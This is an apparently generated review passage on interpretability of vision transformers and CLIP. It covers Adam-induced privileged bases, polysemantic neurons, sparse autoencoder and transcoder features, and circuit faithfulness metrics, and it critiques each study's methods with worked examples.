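In theory, then, a coordinate of the residual stream should be no more special than a random direction. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report that this is false for trained transformers in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common method for adjusting a network's weights during training. According to Anthropic, where they did the work, they ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes.

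Adam's path depends on the axes used to describe the parameters, because it divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have been. Its first step is therefore about equally large for every parameter. If two parameters have gradients of 3 and 1, plain gradient descent moves them in the proportion (3, 1), while Adam moves them in the proportion (1, 1). If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Adam again takes a step of (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) on the original axes.

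*Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation with a 12-million-parameter language model. When trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, the model did not develop special axes in its residual stream. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) adds evidence from vision. Adam trained an image-classifying transformer less well after a random rotation of its parameters, while ResNets were less sensitive to such rotations.

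However, the standard axes are not always the best ones for Adam. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) studies a matrix-fitting problem in which a rotation of the axes changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while reordering the axes and flipping their signs made no difference. Yet across twelve versions of the problem, the rotated axes gave results about as good as the original ones.

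An axis can also be special without representing a concept. *Content based privilege transformer residual streams* describes the privilege that Elhage and colleagues found as a handful of fixed coordinates whose statistics differ from the rest. A coordinate could stand out because its values are unusually large, even if it doesn't respond to anything a person could name.

### Shapes and colours in CLIP

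Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, looked for units in CLIP's image encoder that respond to more than one property. They made 500 images, each with one to five simple objects of varying shape, colour and position. For each unit, they took the 30 images that activated it most and counted how often each of the 16 properties appeared. Unit 563 in block 16 responded to circles, squares and the colour pink, but only weakly to triangles.

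They call these units neurons, but they recorded the 1,024 output values of each of the 24 feed-forward blocks. These values go straight into the residual stream, so the rotation argument applies to them. Bağcı and colleagues split coordinates of the same kind in DINOv2. Unit 563 could mix circles and squares simply because concepts lie at an angle to the axes, so its behaviour does not prove superposition, although the 2025 study concludes that it does.

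The researchers' method of choosing units to examine also favours mixed ones. They picked the units with the lowest entropy, −Σ a_i log a_i, where a_i is property i's share of all the counts. Suppose every top picture contains one object. A unit that responds to circles of any colour in any position has an entropy of about 2.23, because the colours and positions are evenly spread. A unit that responds only to pink circles in the centre has an entropy of 1.10, so it ranks much higher. The method is good at finding units tuned to combinations, but it can't show how common such units are.

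The researchers studied overlap because CLIP often attaches properties to the wrong objects. When CLIP was given the prompt "a green square" and a picture without one, a Grad-CAM heatmap highlighted a red square and a green circle. Properties that shared more units with each other were also closer together in CLIP's final representation, and a simple classifier confused them more often. The correlation was weak, though, and doesn't show that the sharing caused the confusion.

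### Following a neuron to the output

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a hidden neuron by what it adds to CLIP's final representation. This is hard to measure because a neuron adds almost nothing to the class token directly. Most of its influence comes through later attention blocks, which copy information from the patches to the class token.

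Let p_i be the neuron's activation at position i, and let w be the fixed vector that the neuron writes to the stream for each unit of activation. A later attention head h moves this information to the class token with a weight a_i^h, which depends on the image, and a fixed linear map V_h. If P is the model's final projection, the neuron's effect through these heads is

φ = Σ_h Σ_i (p_i · a_i^h)(P · V_h · w).

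The first bracket changes with the image, while the second depends only on the model's weights. The formula leaves out normalisation, effects that pass through later feed-forward blocks, and any influence the neuron has on where the heads attend.

In a 12-block version of CLIP, these effects mattered most in the later feed-forward layers (8 to 10). Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. The effect could point in a different direction for each attention head, but Gandelsman and colleagues found that a single direction per neuron approximated it well. Classification accuracy barely changed when they replaced every effect in a layer with its one-direction version.

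CLIP represents pictures and text in the same space, so the researchers could describe each neuron's direction as a weighted sum of texts. Neuron 2914 in layer 9 pushed the output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet", and its top pictures included boats and cars. One neuron can therefore have a simple effect on the output and still be linked to several concepts.

Gandelsman and colleagues then used this mixing to make CLIP misclassify pictures. To make it classify dogs as deer, for example, they found other concepts that shared important neurons with the deer class, then generated pictures of dogs that included these concepts but no deer. On average, CLIP classified 22.7 of 100 such pictures as deer, compared with 0.3 when the researchers chose the neurons at random. For four other pairs of classes, CLIP chose the intended wrong class for between 5.3 and 8.0 pictures in 100. This is good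 evidence that shared neurons affect decisions, but each attack used 100 neurons, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one.

The usual removal test can understate what neurons do in a transformer. CLIP's accuracy was still 52.3% when the researchers replaced the activations of all neurons in layer 9 with their averages, but it was 29.6% when they replaced only the effects φ with their averages. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later layers make up for a missing signal. Removing a neuron may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly even if the neuron is important.

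Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, applied a related method to a convolutional version of CLIP that ends in an attention layer. Using one direction per channel lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, while using one for each pair of a channel and an attention head caused no loss. The lack of loss follows from the algebra, since a channel's contribution through one head is always a fixed vector multiplied by a number. Splitting channels by head did separate some meanings, although many pairs still mixed concepts. For example, one channel responded to butterflies in general, and its contribution through one head was largest for butterfly patterns on clothing.

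### Dictionary features against the stream's coordinates

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares individual coordinates of CLIP's residual stream with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the class token at several points in that stream. Each unit's monosemanticity score is the average similarity of pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit. In an SAE with as many features as the stream has coordinates, about 90% of the features scored higher than the coordinates.

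After the last layer, features in the better of two kinds of SAE averaged 0.16 at this size, about 12 times the original coordinates' average of 0.0135. But the coordinates' scores were also almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. The scoring method itself can produce this result, because the study rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1, and most images lie in the middle of a coordinate's range.

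Suppose ten images of hockey activate a coordinate at 1, and 990 unrelated images activate it at about 0.5. The similarity is 0.9 between two hockey images and 0.01 between any other two. The score is only about 0.01 because the unrelated pairs far outnumber the hockey pairs, even though the top ten images all show hockey. If a threshold set the other 990 activations to zero, the score would rise to 0.9. A unit can therefore score higher because it is inactive on most images, as well as because it responds to one thing.

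The choice of image model for measuring similarity also matters. With CLIP in place of DINOv2, the averages after the last layer were 0.59 for features and 0.48 for coordinates. In a check of the score, 71 people looked at the top images for two units and chose the more consistent set. They agreed with the score 79% of the time, but the study doesn't report how often they preferred features to coordinates.

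*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tests this more directly. The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of a ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. Without knowing which was which, they rated whether each of a random mix of 640 features and raw neurons per layer was interpretable ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). Sixteen people from outside the field did the same. Both groups found the features clearer than the neurons in every layer. This is the best evidence that features are easier to understand than neurons in a transformer, although a "yes" shows only that a rater thought they saw a pattern, and there was no right answer to check it against.

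The researchers also named 6,600 features across the three models. Features in early layers tended to respond to colours and lines, and those in late layers to objects. Some features depended on how the model divides the image into patches. For example, one responded to L-shaped corners only when the whole corner fell inside a single patch. Another layer contained curve features that together covered every orientation. The researchers present them as counterparts of the curve detectors in convolutional networks.

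### How much of a decision the features carry

The same study used its features to explain decisions by building circuits, which are small networks of units linked from layer to layer. It scores the link from a unit u to a later unit d by

I(u→d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′),

where m is the class score minus the average score of all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. Suppose a "green" feature is 2 above its median, each unit of it raises a "green apple" feature by 0.5, and each unit of that raises m by 3. The link then scores 3 · 0.5 · 2 = 3. This is gradient × input along one path, with the median as the reference point instead of zero.

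The method starts at the last layer and keeps the k most important units, then keeps the k units in the layer below with the strongest links to them, and repeats this for each earlier layer. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the resulting circuit contained features for green in the early layers, for round shapes from layer 6, and for this kind of apple in layer 9.

To test a circuit, the researchers set everything outside it to its median and measured

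faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty),

which is 1 if the circuit alone preserves the class score and 0 if it does no better than keeping nothing. The table gives the results as percentages, averaged over circuits of different sizes for 1,500 images.

| Units in the circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Most important neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
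| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Most important features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

The features did much better than the raw neurons in all three models. Random features were only slightly better than random neurons, so the advantage depends on using attribution to select the right features. It also depends on correcting for noise in the transformer's gradients. Without that correction, the scores in ViT were 74.2 for features and 26.3 for neurons.

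The method gives features an advantage by treating each layer's whole SAE error as a single unit that a circuit can include. A feature circuit can recover everything the dictionary missed in a layer by adding this one unit, which no one can name. It would help to know how faithful the feature circuits are without these error units. Rotating the residual stream as a control would also show whether the original axes are any better than random ones.

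Some features had the effects their names suggested. The ViT used graffiti as a clue for "freight car", and the circuit for a single picture revealed a graffiti feature. When the researchers switched off one such misleading feature for each of seven classes, the model's ability to tell real examples from pictures with only the misleading clue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while its overall accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. They did not switch off individual neurons for comparison.

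Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) describe another causal check on feature names in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*. They gave a model that answers questions about pictures a blank white image, added one feature's direction to the residual stream of its image encoder, and asked what it saw. Its answers matched the features much better than answers based on random directions did. They also corrected some names based on top images. For example, a feature for branches had been described as a bird. The experiment supports particular names for features but doesn't compare features with neurons.

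### Transcoders replace the hidden layer

An SAE on the residual stream describes what the stream contains, but not how a feed-forward block produced it. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that reads the input of a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output. Its features thus stand in for the hidden neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later blocks:

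z^l = φ(W_enc^l · x^l),  ŷ^l = Σ_{k≤l} W_dec^{k→l} · z^k.

Here x^l is the input to the feed-forward block in layer l, ŷ^l is the predicted output, z^l lists the feature strengths, and φ is a nonlinearity that keeps most of them at zero. A "green" feature can appear once, in the layer that computes it, and write to all the later layers that use it. With a separate SAE for each layer, the same concept may need a new feature in each one.

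Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained cross-layer transcoders on CLIP, DINO and an ordinary ViT. To explain one picture, they scored the influence of a source feature s on a later feature t by

A(s→t) = a_s · ∂a_t/∂a_s,

where a_s and a_t are the features' activations. This is gradient × input with another feature as the output. They added up these scores over all patches, then kept the features and links that contributed most to the class score.

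On 50 ImageNet classes, transcoder circuits in CLIP improved faithfulness by an average of 24.4% and completeness by 22.1% over SAE circuits of matched dictionary size and sparsity. Completeness here means how much of the class score disappears when the circuit is removed and the rest is kept, not whether attributions add up to the output.

These gains may partly come from differences in what each dictionary replaces. An SAE replaces the whole residual stream, while a transcoder replaces only what the feed-forward blocks add. The faithfulness formula adjusts for this by measuring each circuit against a model with all of that dictionary's features removed, but the two circuits then explain different parts of the decision. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that transcoders reflect attention only indirectly.

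Transcoder weights don't depend on the picture, so they also allow a more general view of the model. Multiplying what one feature writes by what another reads shows how strongly they connect. Some of these connections are misleading, since features whose directions happen to overlap can seem connected even if they are never active together. The researchers therefore multiplied each connection by how often both features were active together. Removing the ten concepts with the strongest adjusted connections for each class reduced CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22%, while using the unadjusted connections reduced it to 48%.

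In a further test, a classifier built on CLIP often mistook waterbirds for landbirds when they appeared on land. Removing transcoder features that seemed to represent the background raised its accuracy on these pictures from 48% to 71%, while the same procedure with an ordinary SAE raised it to 53%. Accuracy on landbirds fell slightly, from 98% to 95%. Neither this test nor the circuit comparison included the model's own neurons, so the results favour transcoder features over SAE features but don't show that transcoder features are better than neurons.

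### When concepts on patches miss the decision

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, ran into a different problem when they moved from convolutional networks to a transformer. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition, is a variant of NMF that names every direction in advance. A language model proposes 25 visual concepts for a class, such as "pointy ears", and CLIP estimates how well each concept fits each part of an image. The method uses these estimates as the concept strengths and learns only the directions, so that the sum of the directions, weighted by these strengths, is as close as possible to the classifier's activations.

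The researchers measured how well inserting the top concepts restored a prediction and how much deleting them damaged it. On a ResNet34, the method scored 0.97 for insertion and 0.90 for deletion. On the patch vectors near the end of a ViT-B/16, it scored 0.98 for insertion but only 0.02 for deletion.

Akash and colleagues attribute the low deletion score to the classifier's use of the class token, which they left intact. By the time they delete concepts from the patches, the class token already contains information from the patches, so the deletion has little effect. They therefore warn against comparing this score with those for convolutional networks.

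The same explanation casts doubt on the high insertion score. Suppose the class token already determines 98% of the class score and the patches can change only the other 2%. Deleting every patch concept then lowers the score by only 2%, and the score is already at 98% before any are inserted. The classifier also gave the same prediction for 98% of images after the method rebuilt the patch vectors, but the intact class token could explain that too. The agreement therefore may not mean that the rebuilt vectors are accurate, which is a concern because the method allows no negative numbers, while the vectors in a residual stream contain many.

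The heatmaps also located some concepts poorly. The heatmap for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the one for "cold blooded", a concept for crocodiles, highlighted the surrounding rock and water. Some colours and textures, such as a banana's "yellow peel", were located correctly. Attention mixes information between patches, so by this depth a patch vector may describe much more than its own part of the image. Akash and colleagues suggest instead tracing concepts through attention to the class token, as Gandelsman and colleagues did for neurons.

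### Which unit to use where

In the residual stream, the evidence favours dictionary features over single coordinates. The architecture gives little reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful, and the features did better both with blind raters and in circuits. The error units make it hard to say how much better. A feature must also reach the class token to explain a classification.

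Hidden neurons are more credible units. The nonlinearity fixes their axes, they have fairly simple effects on CLIP's output, and people can often recognise what activates them. But many mix concepts, which can change the model's decisions. Transcoder features are the closest alternative because they replace the same computation, but none of these studies compared the two. One could compare them by building circuits from neurons and from transcoder features in the same blocks, without free error units, and measuring how much of the class score each circuit preserves.
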